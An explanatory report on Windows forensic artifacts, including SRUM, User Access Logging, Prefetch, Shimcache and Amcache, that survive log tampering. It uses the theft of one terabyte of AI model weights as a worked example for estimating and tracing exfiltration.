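# Forensic artifacts that survive deliberate log tampering

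## Logs, other records, and the size of a stolen model

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of stored data to establish what happened on a computer or network. Investigators often start with logs, which record sign-ins, commands, errors and other events, and intruders often try to remove them. In a typical case, an intruder gains administrator rights on a company's computer and can then read, change or delete almost anything on it. They copy out a very large file, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers it learned in training), and then clear the logs. Because copying leaves the original in place, an investigator who examines the machine a week later finds the file intact. The logs are empty, so the investigator has to look for evidence elsewhere.

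A good deal of evidence usually survives when an attacker tampers with the logs. Raesa, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics*, developed a method for Windows machines on which an attacker has cleared or disrupted the event logs, the operating system's running record of events. The method uses traces of program execution and file changes that remain on the disk. Raesa and colleagues acknowledge that clearing the Windows event log takes administrator rights or the equivalent, and that an intruder with those rights could tamper with the other traces too. They assume that the traces are still present. That assumption is more likely to hold for a hurried intruder than for a patient one, and some attackers have targeted these other traces as well. An investigator therefore cannot trust a record merely because it survived when the log did not, since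 its reliability also depends on where it was stored and who could reach it.

### Terms

A *host* is a single computer, here usually the one that the intruder controlled. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a *log* as "a record of the events that occur within an organization's computing assets", with one entry for each event. The guide, published by the US standards institute NIST, is still a draft, and the institute is working through public comments on it, according to NIST's *Log Management* page. Read literally, the definition covers almost everything a computer records about itself, and the guide does include performance tuning among the uses of logs. A narrower sense is more useful here, because an intruder who "clears the logs" has normally cleared only the records that defenders routinely read.

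*Log tampering* means clearing, editing or switching off the records that a system keeps for security purposes. MITRE's *Indicator Removal*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, is broader and includes deleting or modifying any artifact to hide an intruder's presence or hinder the defence. In *SoK*, Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 publications on anti-forensics, the obstruction of forensic work, and found that the term "anti-forensics" was vague and inconsistently used. Harris (2006), whose scheme is included in their review, divided anti-forensics into destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its source and counterfeiting it. Under this scheme, clearing a log destroys evidence, switching the log off eliminates the source, and editing an entry counterfeits evidence.

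Editing is the most dangerous of these for an investigator, because a well-edited log looks complete, whereas a cleared log has an obvious gap. *Reasoning about artefact tampering* (Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh, 2026) warns that undetected tampering leads investigations to incorrect findings. Editing is also harder. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) notes that the Windows event viewer can clear the event logs but cannot change an entry in them. An intruder who wants to rewrite an entry needs other software, and bringing it onto the host may leave further traces.

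A *forensic artifact* is any stored trace from which an investigator can infer what happened, whether or not anyone made it for that purpose. Neale and colleagues prefer the word to "evidence" because "evidence" can imply that the object helps to prove something, which it may not. Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025), in *SoK*, describe event reconstruction as an attempt to infer past activity from digital artifacts. Such an inference can fail even when nobody has altered the artifact.

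*Exfiltration* is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems. An *off-host record* is a record held on another device or by another organisation, which an intruder cannot change by controlling the host alone. A simple way to create one is to send log entries elsewhere as they arise. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1070 Indicator Removal* advises forwarding events automatically to a log server with as little delay as possible. An intruder can still delete an entry while it is waiting on the host. Raesa and colleagues note that organisations usually forward only event logs, so most other artifacts never leave the machine.

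A *retention window* is how long a record lasts before someone deletes it or new data overwrites it. A short window can defeat an investigation even if no one tampers with the records. Vanini and colleagues list the passage of time, along with tampering, as a problem for event reconstruction, because a machine in normal use keeps overwriting old data.

### Why computers keep other records

Most records that survive log tampering exist for reasons that have little to do with security. An operating system has to run old programs on new versions, so it records which programs it has encountered and checks whether any of them need special treatment. To start programs quickly, it can also record which files a program read the last time it started and load them early the next time.

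Many file systems record a change to the disk before making it, so that if the power fails partway through, the system can identify the unfinished change and recover. Snapshots and backups preserve older states in case someone needs to go back to them. Software makers collect diagnostic data to find faults. Operators of large systems measure disk, processor and network activity to see when they will need more capacity, and cloud providers count the bytes that leave a customer's systems because they charge for them.

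Such records last because engineers keep them running to prevent something from breaking, slowing down or going unpaid, and because an intruder may not know they exist. But each record holds only what its purpose requires. A start-up record needs a program's name but not the address to which the program sent data, and a bill needs the total number of bytes but not the names of the files.

Windows, for example, records diagnostic data that Microsoft uses to fix problems and improve its software. It stores this data in files on the host before sending part of it to Microsoft, usually every 15 minutes. Han, Park and colleagues gathered 340 of these files from machines running Windows 7, 8.1 and 10, and extracted more than two million entries (*Forensic analysis of the Windows telemetry for diagnostics*, 2020). The entries included histories of running programs, installed and removed applications,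 and connections to external storage devices.

The files have a fixed size, and when one is full, Windows overwrites old data. On the systems that Han and colleagues examined, the history of running programs went back about three months. Windows recorded that history only at the two highest of its four collection levels, so some machines would have had none. The three-month figure needs checking on a current machine, because Vanini and colleagues warn that a new version of an operating system can make earlier knowledge of its traces incorrect.

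When someone may have copied a large amount of data, the records worth checking include a Windows database that counts the bytes each program sends and receives over the network, snapshots of earlier disk states, router summaries of network connections, and cloud bills.

### Two questions to put to every record

An investigator can sort this mass of material by asking of each record who can alter it and what it shows.

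Roughly four groups of people could alter a record. Anyone who can run a program under an ordinary user's account can change some of the records on a host. Only the host's administrator can change many of the others, but an intruder may have gained administrator rights. The network administrator can alter records on routers, firewalls and central log servers. Cloud providers and internet carriers also keep records for themselves, which people inside the organisation normally can't alter. Which records an intruder can change therefore depends on the credentials they hold. For example, a central log server protects records from someone who controls a single computer, but only until that person also obtains the network administrator's credentials.

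Vanini and colleagues offer a finer way to judge records on the host itself. They rate each one on seven factors, from 1 for low concern about tampering to 3 for high:

- whether the user can see the record
- whether the user has permission to change it
- whether the machine has software that can edit it
- whether there are signs that someone used such software
- whether encryption protects it
- how hard its format is to edit by hand
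- how regular its structure is, since a regular structure makes changes easier to automate

Vanini and colleagues do not add the ratings up, because there are no data on how much each factor should count. In one of their worked cases, about the connection of a USB device, the Windows event logs get a 3 for permissions on a machine where the user can access them and a 1 on a corporate machine where the user cannot. If there are signs that an intruder has raised their own privileges, they say the investigator should treat the protected files as accessible.

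They intend these simple ratings for ordinary investigations and say that highly advanced attackers would require finer scoring. Their examples also leave out external sources such as network server logs, though they acknowledge that these are important. Both limits matter for stolen model weights, because it is reasonable to assume a capable intruder, and external sources may be the only ones that intruder can't reach. The wider literature has a similar gap. Of the 123 publications that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 62 dealt with data storage, 4 with network forensics and 3 with the cloud.

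An intruder may be able to alter any record on the host, so relying on a single one is risky, but altering several so that they still agree with one another is much harder. Vanini and colleagues cite an earlier study of Windows which concluded that none of the sources it discussed is reliable, because all of them can be modified or deleted. They also report that experiments found a high probability of detecting tampering, especially with the data that a file system keeps about its files.

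In a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, examiners had to determine whether someone had altered the databases on a server. Vanini and colleagues recount that the examiners recovered older backups, compared the versions to find rows that had changed or disappeared, and checked the times inside the databases against those in the file system to detect backdating. According to Neale and colleagues, the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which heard the case in 2020, described this forensic work as integral to uncovering the extent of the tampering.

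How well a record resists tampering doesn't determine what it can show. Findings can range from the presence of a program to the content of the data that left the system, and each leaves some questions unanswered.

| What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A program existed on the host | Whether anyone ran it |
| A program ran | Whether it read or sent the file |
| Bytes moved | Which data they carried, and to where |
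| Where the bytes went | What they contained, and who controls the destination |
| What the bytes contained | Who was behind the transfer |

The content of a transfer is the hardest part to establish afterwards, because encryption hides it from devices along the route and few organisations store their network traffic in full. Investigators therefore often have to rely on the amount of data sent. If the model's weights occupy one terabyte and the host sent out slightly more than that in a single night, the match suggests that the weights were taken. A backup of about the same size would produce the same figure, so the investigator needs the destination or the name of the sending program to rule that out.

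The records that are hardest to tamper with are often the least detailed. A provider's bill is very hard for an intruder to change but may show only a total, while a record on the host may name the program, but the same intruder may be able to edit it. This is a reason to combine them. Vanini and colleagues use an existing scale for the strength of digital evidence, on which a conclusion gains weight when several independent sources agree, and more so when those sources are hard to tamper with.

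### The one-terabyte example

An argument from quantity needs an expected quantity, and for model weights it is easy to work out. A model's parameters are its individual learned numbers, and nearly all of the file consists of them. Networks transmit bits, of which there are eight in a byte. So:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ link speed in bits per second

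A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Sending it means sending 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Link speed | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second (Mb/s) | 80,000 seconds, about 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) | 8,000 seconds, about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 Gb/s | 800 seconds, about 13 minutes |

The middle row is the *one-terabyte example*, in which 1 TB of weights leaves the host at a steady 1 Gb/s (125 megabytes per second) over 2 hours 13 minutes.

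One trillion parameters is a realistic size for a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral published the weights of a model that size in October 2026. Nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, but open models give outsiders a known size to use in calculations, and developers of secret models seldom disclose theirs. Mistral Large 4 activates only 52 billion of its parameters for each task, but a thief would still have to take the full trillion because different inputs use different parts of the model.

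A model's file size depends on how many bytes store each parameter. At two bytes each, a common choice, the same trillion parameters fill 2 TB and take twice as long to transfer. Developers can also store parameters at lower precision to save memory. The model card *Kimi K3*, for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a 4-bit format for the weights. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 TB and take about 3 hours 7 minutes to transfer at 1 Gb/s. The real file should be somewhat larger, since such formats also store scaling factors, and a model may keep some parameters at higher precision.

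Measured byte counts and transfer times can differ from these figures. Packet addresses and other overhead add a few percent to the traffic. Some software counts in powers of two and shows 10¹² bytes as about 931 gigabytes. The link speed in the formula is that of the slowest stretch of the route, which other users may share, so the calculated time is a minimum for an uncompressed copy. An intruder can also compress the file or deliberately slow the transfer.

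Transfer speed affects some records more than others. A counter that adds up outgoing bytes records one terabyte whether the copy takes 13 minutes or 22 hours. A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes would take about 27 readings during a one-terabyte copy at 1 Gb/s, but only two or three at 10 Gb/s.

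## Windows databases that count network bytes and record server access

Windows counts the bytes that each program sends and receives, and writes the counts to a database about once an hour. The component that does this, the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM), arrived with Windows 8 and runs by default. Its purpose is to track how programs use the processor, the network and the battery. Microsoft's *Powercfg command-line options* documents a command that extracts estimates of energy use from SRUM. The "App history" tab of the Windows Task Manager shows a small part of the same data.

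Few investigators knew about SRUM until 2015, when Yogesh Khatri of Champlain College published *Forensic implications of System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM) data in Windows 8*. In the abstract of a talk for SANS, a security training organisation, Khatri wrote that SRUM continuously records each running program's owner, processor cycles, bytes read and written, and network data sent and received. Few other records on a host put a program, a user and an amount of traffic in one row.

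Windows Server has another database, User Access Logging, which records the accounts that connected to the server and their source addresses, but not how many bytes they transferred. Both databases are stored in separate files from the event logs, so clearing the logs does not delete them.

### How SRUM makes a record

The Diagnostic Policy Service, a background service that helps Windows find faults, collects the counts. In Windows 8 it first stored them in the registry, the central store of Windows settings, and moved them to the database about every 60 minutes and at a clean shutdown. According to *Evidence of Execution* (2026), a detailed guide to SRUM, Windows 10 and 11 still write to the database hourly but no longer store the counts in the registry first. However, Cohen's *Digging into the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM)* and Fischer's *Beyond Windows Forensics with Built-in Microsoft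 Tooling* (2019) describe the registry stage without limiting it to Windows 8. Fischer was summarising Khatri's work on Windows 8, which may explain part of the disagreement. Investigators need the registry anyway to translate some of SRUM's codes, so they lose nothing by collecting it along with the database.

*An Overview of SRUM Forensics* (2022) describes SRUM as collecting data every hour and at shutdown, but tests in *Evidence of Execution* found the shutdown write unreliable in Windows 10 version 2004, released in 2020, and later versions. When testers shut a machine down twice within ten minutes, Windows did not write the records until the machine had started again and run past the 60-minute mark. An investigator who copies the disk of a machine that went down soon after a theft may therefore find no record of the last part of the transfer.

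The database is a single file, SRUDB.dat, in a Windows system folder. Three of its tables hold most of the useful evidence:

| Table | What a row holds |
|---|---|
| Network Data Usage | Program, user, network interface, bytes sent, bytes received |
| Network Connectivity Usage | Network interface, network joined, start and length of the connection |
| Application Resource Usage | Program, user, processor cycles, bytes read and written |

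The source code of Plaso, an open-source tool that builds forensic timelines, shows how a row in the first table is structured. The AppId and UserId columns hold only numbers, which a separate table translates. AppId corresponds to a program's path or the name of a Windows service, and UserId to a security identifier, the string Windows uses to identify an account. InterfaceLuid identifies the network interface, and BytesSent and BytesRecvd record how many bytes were sent and received. The InterfaceLuid value includes the interface type, so an examiner can distinguish between Ethernet, Wi-Fi and a tunnel such as a virtual private network (VPN). Microsoft's *Guidance for Incident Responders* points out that a program's row can remain after the program has been deleted.

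The timestamp on a row shows when Windows wrote the row to the database, not when the activity happened. Many rows have the same timestamp to the second, and each covers all activity since the previous write. *Evidence of Execution* advises examiners to calculate the intervals between writes and look for any that differ from an hour by more than about ten minutes, since these often mean the machine was off or asleep.

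### A one-terabyte copy in SRUM

In the one-terabyte example, the program sends 450 GB per hour for two full hours and a further 800 seconds. If SRUM writes on the hour, the rows for the sending program should look like this:

| Row written at | Copy starts at 22:00 | Copy starts at 22:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 450 GB | 150 GB |
| 00:00 | 450 GB | 450 GB |
| 01:00 | 100 GB | 400 GB |

The total is 1,000 GB in both cases, and the split between rows narrows down the time of the copy. In the right-hand column, the middle row covers a full hour, so the average speed was 125 MB per second. At that speed, 150 GB takes 1,200 seconds, so the copy began at about 22:40. The last 400 GB takes 3,200 seconds, so the copy ended at about 00:53. This works only if the program sent at a steady speed and the examiner uses the real intervals between writes. If the speed varied, the examiner can say only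 that the program started sending before 23:00 and stopped after midnight.

A slower copy produces more rows, each with fewer bytes. At 100 Mb/s, it would produce 22 hourly rows of 45 GB and one of 10 GB, and 45 GB an hour might not stand out on a machine that runs backups. An examiner should therefore add up each program's rows over several days as well as look for a large single hour. At 10 Gb/s, the whole copy fits in one row, or in two if Windows writes a row partway through the copy.

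*Evidence of Execution* notes that SRUM's figures include protocol overhead and retransmitted data. A transfer of 1 TB of uncompressed weights should therefore show as somewhat more than 1,000 GB.

The table of connections can narrow the timing given by a program's hourly row. In one example in *Evidence of Execution*, SRUM wrote a row at 06:23 for a Wi-Fi connection that began at 05:54:08 and lasted 68 seconds. A connection that short could not have carried a large model at ordinary Wi-Fi speeds. The registry can supply the wireless network's name and the times the computer first and last connected to it, which helps most when an employee has taken a laptop elsewhere to send the data.

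### What the rows leave out

The network table has no column for the remote address, port or file name. A row can show that a particular program, under a particular account, sent 450 GB over a wired connection during a particular hour, but not whether the data went to an intruder or a local backup server.

The program's name can also mislead. Windows runs many services inside shared processes, and some of those services transfer files for other programs. SRUM can record a service by name (comments in Plaso's code give DiagTrack, the Windows telemetry service, as an example), but that name may not reveal which program requested the transfer. Malicious code can also run inside a legitimate program, and its traffic should then appear under that program's name. When an employee copies files from a shared folder, the bytes should appear under Windows Explorer "or similar processes", according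 to *Evidence of Execution*. But Windows does much of its file sharing in the core of the operating system, so an examiner should also check the entries for the system itself.

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so the host's SRUM may attribute all of its traffic to the virtualisation software, or not record it at all. Any further detail is in the virtual machine's own SRUM. A VPN can make one transfer look like two, because the sending program's bytes may be recorded on the tunnel interface and the VPN software's bytes on the physical one. Examiners should total each interface separately, since adding them together would make a 1 TB theft look like 2 TB.

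### How accurate are the counts?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test that compares SRUM's network counts with transfers of known size. The tests in *Evidence of Execution* cover when Windows writes and deletes records. *SRUM-DUMP Version 3* (Baggett, 2025) demonstrates Baggett's software with an imaginary case in which a program called malware.exe sends 500 MB of stolen documents over Wi-Fi. Baggett also says that the network table does not list the program directly and that readers should match it by time, but Plaso reads a column of program numbers from that table, which makes a direct link possible.

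The missing test would not be difficult. A tester could send files of known size with several programs over wired, wireless and VPN connections, let some transfers span the hourly write, and compare SRUM's totals with a capture of the traffic. Until someone does this, an investigator whose case depends on byte counts should run a small version of the test on a machine with the same Windows build and sending program. According to comments in Plaso's code, the meaning of some SRUM values is undocumented.

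The counts of bytes that programs read and write need even more caution. In principle, a program that copies a 1 TB file should show about 1 TB read, whatever happens to the data afterwards. *Evidence of Execution* concludes that there is not enough research to rely on these columns in all circumstances and recommends looking for supporting evidence elsewhere.

SRUM may also miss traffic when no one has tampered with it. Ctrl.blog's *Fixing the Windows 10 Data usage report when it stops counting data* traced an out-of-date usage report to old network and security products that rely on an obsolete type of driver. The report still listed software the user had removed at least a week earlier and omitted a program in current use. Intel acknowledges that its Killer networking software leaves Windows' Network Data Usage driver stopped. Neither page mentions SRUM, but SRUM's network table has almost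 the same name as that driver, so it is reasonable to suspect the same gap there. An examiner who finds no network rows should check for such products before suspecting an intruder.

Possible gaps in SRUM's records also make a missing entry weaker evidence that nothing happened. *Evidence of Execution* describes a case in which investigators seized a workstation and left it switched on. A defence expert alleged that someone had then signed in and planted evidence, and examiners used SRUM to show that no user had started a program after the seizure. This is a good use of SRUM if other rows show that it was still recording at the time. Otherwise, the lack of entries might only mean that SRUM had stopped recording.

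### Which machines keep SRUM, and for how long

According to Microsoft's guide for incident responders, SRUM exists on Windows 8 and later and on Windows Server 2019 and later, so Windows Server 2016 lacks it. A more serious limitation, also described in the guide, is that SRUM on Windows Server does not fill in the network data as it does on desktop editions. A server that sent out a terabyte of weights may have a SRUM record of the program and the account that ran it, but the byte counts in the worked example would be absent. The example applies to a workstation, such as a researcher's desktop through which an intruder routed the copy.

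Microsoft's guide gives no retention window. In announcing the guide, Microsoft warned that SRUM's storage is finite and that new data can overwrite old data without notice. Practitioners give figures that overlap:

- 30 days by default, which administrators can change, in Elcomsoft's *Analyzing the Windows SRUM Database*
- up to 30 days, from Baggett
- roughly 30 to 60 days, from SANS and *Evidence of Execution*
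- often more than 60 days, from Cohen

An investigator can reasonably expect the database to hold 30 days of records but can't count on finding older ones. *Evidence of Execution* found that when a computer had been off for weeks, Windows usually deleted records past the 30-day limit as soon as it started again. Copying the disk before turning the machine on avoids this loss. Snapshots of the disk may also contain older versions of the database.

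### Is SRUM "tamper-resistant"?

*Evidence of Execution* describes SRUM's records as "tamper-resistant", which is a fair description if the person tampering is an ordinary user. Task Manager has a button to delete the usage history, but in tests it did not immediately remove the records from the database. Windows also usually locks the database file while the system is running, as Cohen observes, so forensic tools have to read it from the disk at a lower level.

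NinjaOne's *How to reset network data usage in Windows 10* lists local administrator rights among the requirements for resetting the statistics. An intruder who was able to clear the event logs can therefore usually remove SRUM's records too, if they know about them. Elcomsoft remarks that most users don't know SRUM exists and that forensic specialists often overlook it.

Vanini and colleagues use seven factors to judge how well data resists tampering. SRUM does well on visibility, since users see only a summary, and on format, since nobody can sensibly edit the file by hand. It does badly on permissions once an intruder is an administrator. It also has a regular structure, and Microsoft publishes a programming interface for this kind of database, so software can edit it.

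Deleting SRUM records tends to leave traces. A workstation in daily use for a year should have at least a month of SRUM history, so a database that begins on the night of the suspected theft needs an explanation. If only some rows are gone, an examiner can look for gaps in the record numbers and for hours when a program appears in one table but not in another. These are reasons to look further, but a missing network row doesn't by itself show deletion, because most programs send nothing in a given hour and so have no row for it.

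### User Access Logging

Windows Server has included User Access Logging since the 2012 version, and it runs by default. Microsoft intended it to help administrators count the users and devices that rely on a server, partly to buy the right number of software licences. According to Microsoft's *Get Started with User Access Logging*, it stores the user name, the client's IP address, the server role, the first and last times of access, and the number of accesses. A role is a job the server performs, such as sharing files, running a website or assigning network addresses.

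According to an overview by the security company CrowdStrike, the main table has one row for each combination of account, address and role, so a person who connects from two computers has two rows. Each row gives exact times only for the first and last access of the year, but it also has a column for each day's access count. An investigator can therefore see that an account accessed a file server 40 times on 3 March, but not at what hour.

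The server keeps one User Access Logging database for the current year and one for each of the two years before it, so the history runs to just over two years in January and nearly three by December. This explains an apparent disagreement between Microsoft's introduction, which allows for up to three years of data, and its *Manage User Access Logging*, which refers to up to two. The history goes back much further than SRUM's, which makes it useful when a theft is discovered late.

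In a CrowdStrike example using simulated data, an investigator knows that someone used PsExec, a tool for running programs on other computers, to start a malicious file on a web server at 19:53:08 on 4 November 2020. New entries have overwritten the event logs, and nobody had forwarded copies elsewhere. User Access Logging shows that one account connected to the server three times from a single internal address, first at 19:53:07 and last at 19:53:08, and never again that year. The investigator now has an account to suspect and the next computer to examine.

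The row in that example belongs to the File Server role, which covers SMB, the protocol for Windows file sharing. Windows records SMB access even if nobody has set the machine up as a file server. It also uses SMB for some remote administration, so a File Server row does not prove that the user opened a shared file. The row also does not show how much they copied, because one access could be viewing a list of folders or starting a terabyte transfer.

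The two databases are more useful together. Suppose an intruder who controls a researcher's workstation copies the weights to it from a Windows file server and then sends them out. User Access Logging on the server should show the researcher's account connecting from the workstation's address that day, and SRUM on the workstation should show about 1 TB received and about 1 TB sent. If the intruder never gained control of the server, its access record serves as an off-host record.

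Servers that train or run large AI models may not have User Access Logging records. Microsoft advises against using the feature on servers that connect directly to the internet or whose main purpose is extremely high performance, such as high-performance computing. AI servers fit the second description, so their administrators may have switched it off. The feature also stops counting each client's requests at 65,535 a day, a limit that busy servers can reach.

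An intruder with administrator rights on the server can switch off User Access Logging or delete its files, since Microsoft lets administrators do both by design. The service also deletes the whole set of databases if it cannot repair a damaged one, then starts again as if on a new computer. If a server has run for three years but has only a week of access history, the logging has been reset, and an investigator needs other evidence to tell whether a fault or an intruder caused it.

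### Deleted records in the shared database format

SRUM and User Access Logging store data in the Extensible Storage Engine (ESE) format, which Microsoft also uses for Windows Search and Windows Update. An ESE file consists of a header followed by pages of equal size. The pages form a tree, in which upper pages point to lower ones so that the engine can find a record quickly. Each page contains a short header, then the records, and at the end a list of tags that give the position and size of each record. A catalogue table describes the columns of the other tables.

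Kim, Park and Lee (2016), in *Recovery method of deleted records and tables from ESE database*, wrote a small program that deleted records through Microsoft's programming interface and then examined the file. The engine had lowered the record count in the page header but left the old records and their tags in place. When they deleted a whole table, the engine marked pages as empty without wiping them. Old records also survived when a growing tree turned a data page into one that pointed to other pages.

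Their recovery method first recovers deleted entries from the catalogue, which show what columns a deleted table had. It then goes through every page, including those the tree no longer points to, because the header of an abandoned page still holds the number of its table. Surviving tags show where each record starts and ends. If the tags are gone, the software tests possible starting points against seven conditions, such as whether the record would fit on the page.

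Kim and colleagues tested the method on ten database files from Windows programs, including web browsers, Windows Search, Windows Mail and the Cortana assistant. For ordinary records, their results matched those of a tool that used Microsoft's interface. For deleted records, they compared the method with ESECarve, an existing recovery tool, on the tables that ESECarve could handle. Both found the same number of records, but only ESECarve lost the final field of each one. In browser data, that field held the addresses of visited websites and the locations of downloads.

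The experiment shows that deleted records can be recovered, but the paper does not say what fraction of a known set came back. None of the ten files was a SRUM or User Access Logging database. The method should work on them because they use the same format, but this needs testing. *Evidence of Execution* recommends ESECarve for deleted SRUM records, although in 2016 Kim and colleagues found that it worked only on browser and Windows Search databases. An examiner should try the current version on a known SRUM file first. Recovery also fails when new records have overwritten the old ones, or when a record's header is damaged and the examiner does not know the table's columns.

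Investigators can easily destroy remnants of deleted records by repairing a SRUM database. Machines in an active investigation rarely shut down cleanly, so their SRUM databases are often in an inconsistent state that Windows' built-in repair tool can fix. The repair changes the file, so the examiner should repair a copy and search the untouched original for deleted records.

Windows routinely deletes SRUM rows once they pass the retention limit, so a recovered row suggests tampering only if it was deleted before then. For example, a row from last week showing that a program sent 450 GB in an hour should still have been in the table. A row from three months ago was probably deleted routinely, but recovering it may extend the history a little further back.

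## Windows caches that show which programs ran

SRUM can show how much traffic a program called update.exe used, but investigators still need to know what that program was. Three other Windows records, Prefetch, Shimcache and Amcache, can help identify it and sometimes show when it started. Windows keeps these records to make programs start faster or to keep old ones working, and stores them apart from the event logs, so clearing the logs doesn't remove them.

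Some entries in these caches show that Windows ran a program, but others show only that the program file was once at a particular place on the disk. The two are easy to confuse because Windows may add a program to a cache when somebody starts it, when an installer copies it to the disk, or when somebody merely opens the folder it is in. A cache may therefore list a file-transfer program in an employee's downloads folder even if the employee never used it.

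### Prefetch

A program needs data from many files when it starts, and finding them all on the disk takes time. Microsoft's *What is application launch prefetching* gives the example of Notepad, which uses parts of 30 files. If a disk took 10 milliseconds to find each one, finding them all would take 300 milliseconds. Windows therefore monitors up to the first ten seconds of a program's launch and writes a list of what the program loaded to a small Prefetch file. At the next launch, it reads the listed data in large batches. In Microsoft's tests, launch times improved by 10% to 80%.

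A Prefetch file's name, such as WINWORD.EXE-2437DA78.pf, contains the program's name followed by a code calculated from the program's path. A program run from two folders therefore gets two Prefetch files. For some programs the calculation also includes the options given at launch, which is why a healthy machine has many Prefetch files for svchost.exe, the shared process that runs Windows services.

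A Prefetch file contains a run count and, since Windows 8, the times of the last eight runs. According to Microsoft's guide for incident responders, examiners can usually recover the time of the first run too, because Windows creates the file within about ten seconds of it. An examiner may thus have nine run times for a program that ran 50 times. Windows keeps up to 1,024 Prefetch files and discards the oldest first.

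Windows enables Prefetch by default on desktop editions but not on Windows Server. This is a serious gap in an investigation of stolen weights, since a server is a likely place to keep them.

Prefetch also does not record who ran the program, as *Evidence of Execution* points out. The Background Activity Moderator, a Windows 10 service that controls background programs, can show this because it stores run times under each user's security identifier. UserAssist, another registry record, covers programs with a graphical interface. Its run count can rise when a user only looks up where a program is stored, so Microsoft advises examiners to rely on how long the program's window was in use.

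The list of loaded files can show more than the program's name. The security company Group-IB described an attack in which the criminal group Cobalt used CMSTP, a legitimate Windows program for installing network connection profiles, to run a malicious script. CMSTP's Prefetch file listed the script, which the attackers had saved as a numbered text file. In another Group-IB example, the Prefetch file for a secure-deletion tool listed the files it had deleted.

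The list covers only the first ten seconds after launch. If someone opens a file-transfer program, signs in to a remote server and picks the weights file a minute later, the list will probably not include the weights. A command-line tool that receives the file's name at launch is more likely to open the weights in time for them to be listed.

### Shimcache

When a new version of Windows would break an old program, Windows can insert a *shim*, a small piece of code that makes the system behave as the program expects. To manage shims, Windows records the program files it encounters in the Application Compatibility Cache, or Shimcache. On current systems, each entry holds the file's path and last-modified time. Windows adds an entry when a program runs, but it can also add one when the file merely appears in a File Explorer window.

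*ShimCache and AmCache Forensic Analysis 2026* (Ray, 2025) lists Shimcache among the records available by default on all modern versions of Windows, including servers. It holds 1,024 entries, compared with 96 on Windows XP and 512 on Windows Server 2003.

Windows keeps the Shimcache list in memory and writes it to the registry only when the machine shuts down or restarts properly. If a server has run for months without a restart, its registry copy may contain nothing about a theft last week, and cutting the power would destroy the newer entries. An examiner should copy the machine's memory first, because forensic tools can extract Shimcache from it.

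The time in an entry often misleads people because it shows when the program file's contents last changed, which may be years before the file reached this computer. The order of the entries is more informative, since the newest are at the top. Windows also adds an entry when someone renames or moves a file. Suppose a.exe is tenth in the list and scvhost.exe, whose name is nearly identical to a Windows program's, is fifth. If both have exactly the same modification time, Microsoft considers it safe to conclude with high confidence that somebody renamed a.exe to scvhost.exe.

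The security company Mandiant used the order of Shimcache entries to date an attack. *Caching Out* (Parisi, 2015) describes a Windows Server 2003 machine on which Shimcache was the only evidence for the earliest part of the intrusion. The list held two entries for the attacker's malware, but both had modification times from 2003, which didn't help date the attack. Directly below each was an entry for PSEXESVC.EXE, a file that the remote-control tool PsExec creates on the target computer each time someone uses it. The file's modification time therefore shows when PsExec ran. The two times were 11 October 2012 and 8 October 2013.

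Parisi concluded that the malware was at least present on the machine in October 2012, which became the earliest known date of the compromise. It had probably run then too, since its entry came immediately after PsExec's. Mandiant still had this evidence because it had collected Shimcache from many machines at the start of the investigation. When its analysts examined this server two months later, newer entries had pushed the 2012 ones out of the list.

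### Amcache and the French agency's tests

Amcache belongs to the same compatibility system but stores much more about each program. An entry can include the program's path, size, publisher, version, compilation date and the developer's original filename. It also includes a SHA-1 hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that an examiner can look up in databases of known software. Windows keeps Amcache in its own registry-format file on both desktops and servers. Windows may first write new data to log files alongside it, so examiners should collect those too. Microsoft's guide gives no maximum number of entries.

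The most detailed tests of Amcache are in *Analysis of the AmCache* (Lagny, 2019), from the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Lagny installed and ran programs on successive versions of Windows and checked what Windows recorded each time. On Windows 7, which used an earlier form of the record, Lagny ran the installer for Wireshark, a program that captures network traffic. Windows recorded four other programs that started during the installation, but not the installer itself. When Lagny then opened Wireshark for the first time, Windows recorded only a helper program.

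Small differences in where and when a program ran also affected whether it appeared. Windows 7 recorded one test program when it ran from a folder inside Documents, but not from Documents itself. It recorded programs in a user's folders if they ran as soon as they arrived, but not if the user waited several hours. It recorded nothing that ran from a USB drive or a network share. The later format seems to do better with external devices. Singh and Singh, in *Leveraging the Windows Amcache.hve File in Forensic Investigations*, found it useful for tracing programs run from them, as well as deleted programs.

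From Windows 8, Amcache had a separate list of programs that did not belong to any installed application. Lagny found that a program on this list had actually run, which gave examiners a simple test for execution. Microsoft emptied the list in version 1709 of Windows 10, released in 2017, and did not move its contents elsewhere. Since then, according to Lagny, the main list has mixed three kinds of program file:

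- programs with a graphical interface that ran and needed a shim
- programs and drivers that arrived with an installed application
- programs that a scheduled task, the Microsoft Compatibility Appraiser, found in the Program Files folders or on a user's desktop

Only the first kind proves execution, and its timestamp is the time of the program's first run. For the others, the timestamp may show only when the scheduled task noticed the file. Windows 10 also stopped recording most programs without a graphical interface, which matters in data theft cases because many copying tools run from the command line.

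Lagny warns that the findings come from experiments rather than Windows' source code, and that they support conclusions only from entries that are present, so a missing entry does not show that a program never ran. Lagny also warns that the behaviour depends on the version of certain Windows components, which updates can replace, so an examiner cannot determine which rules apply from the name of the operating system alone.

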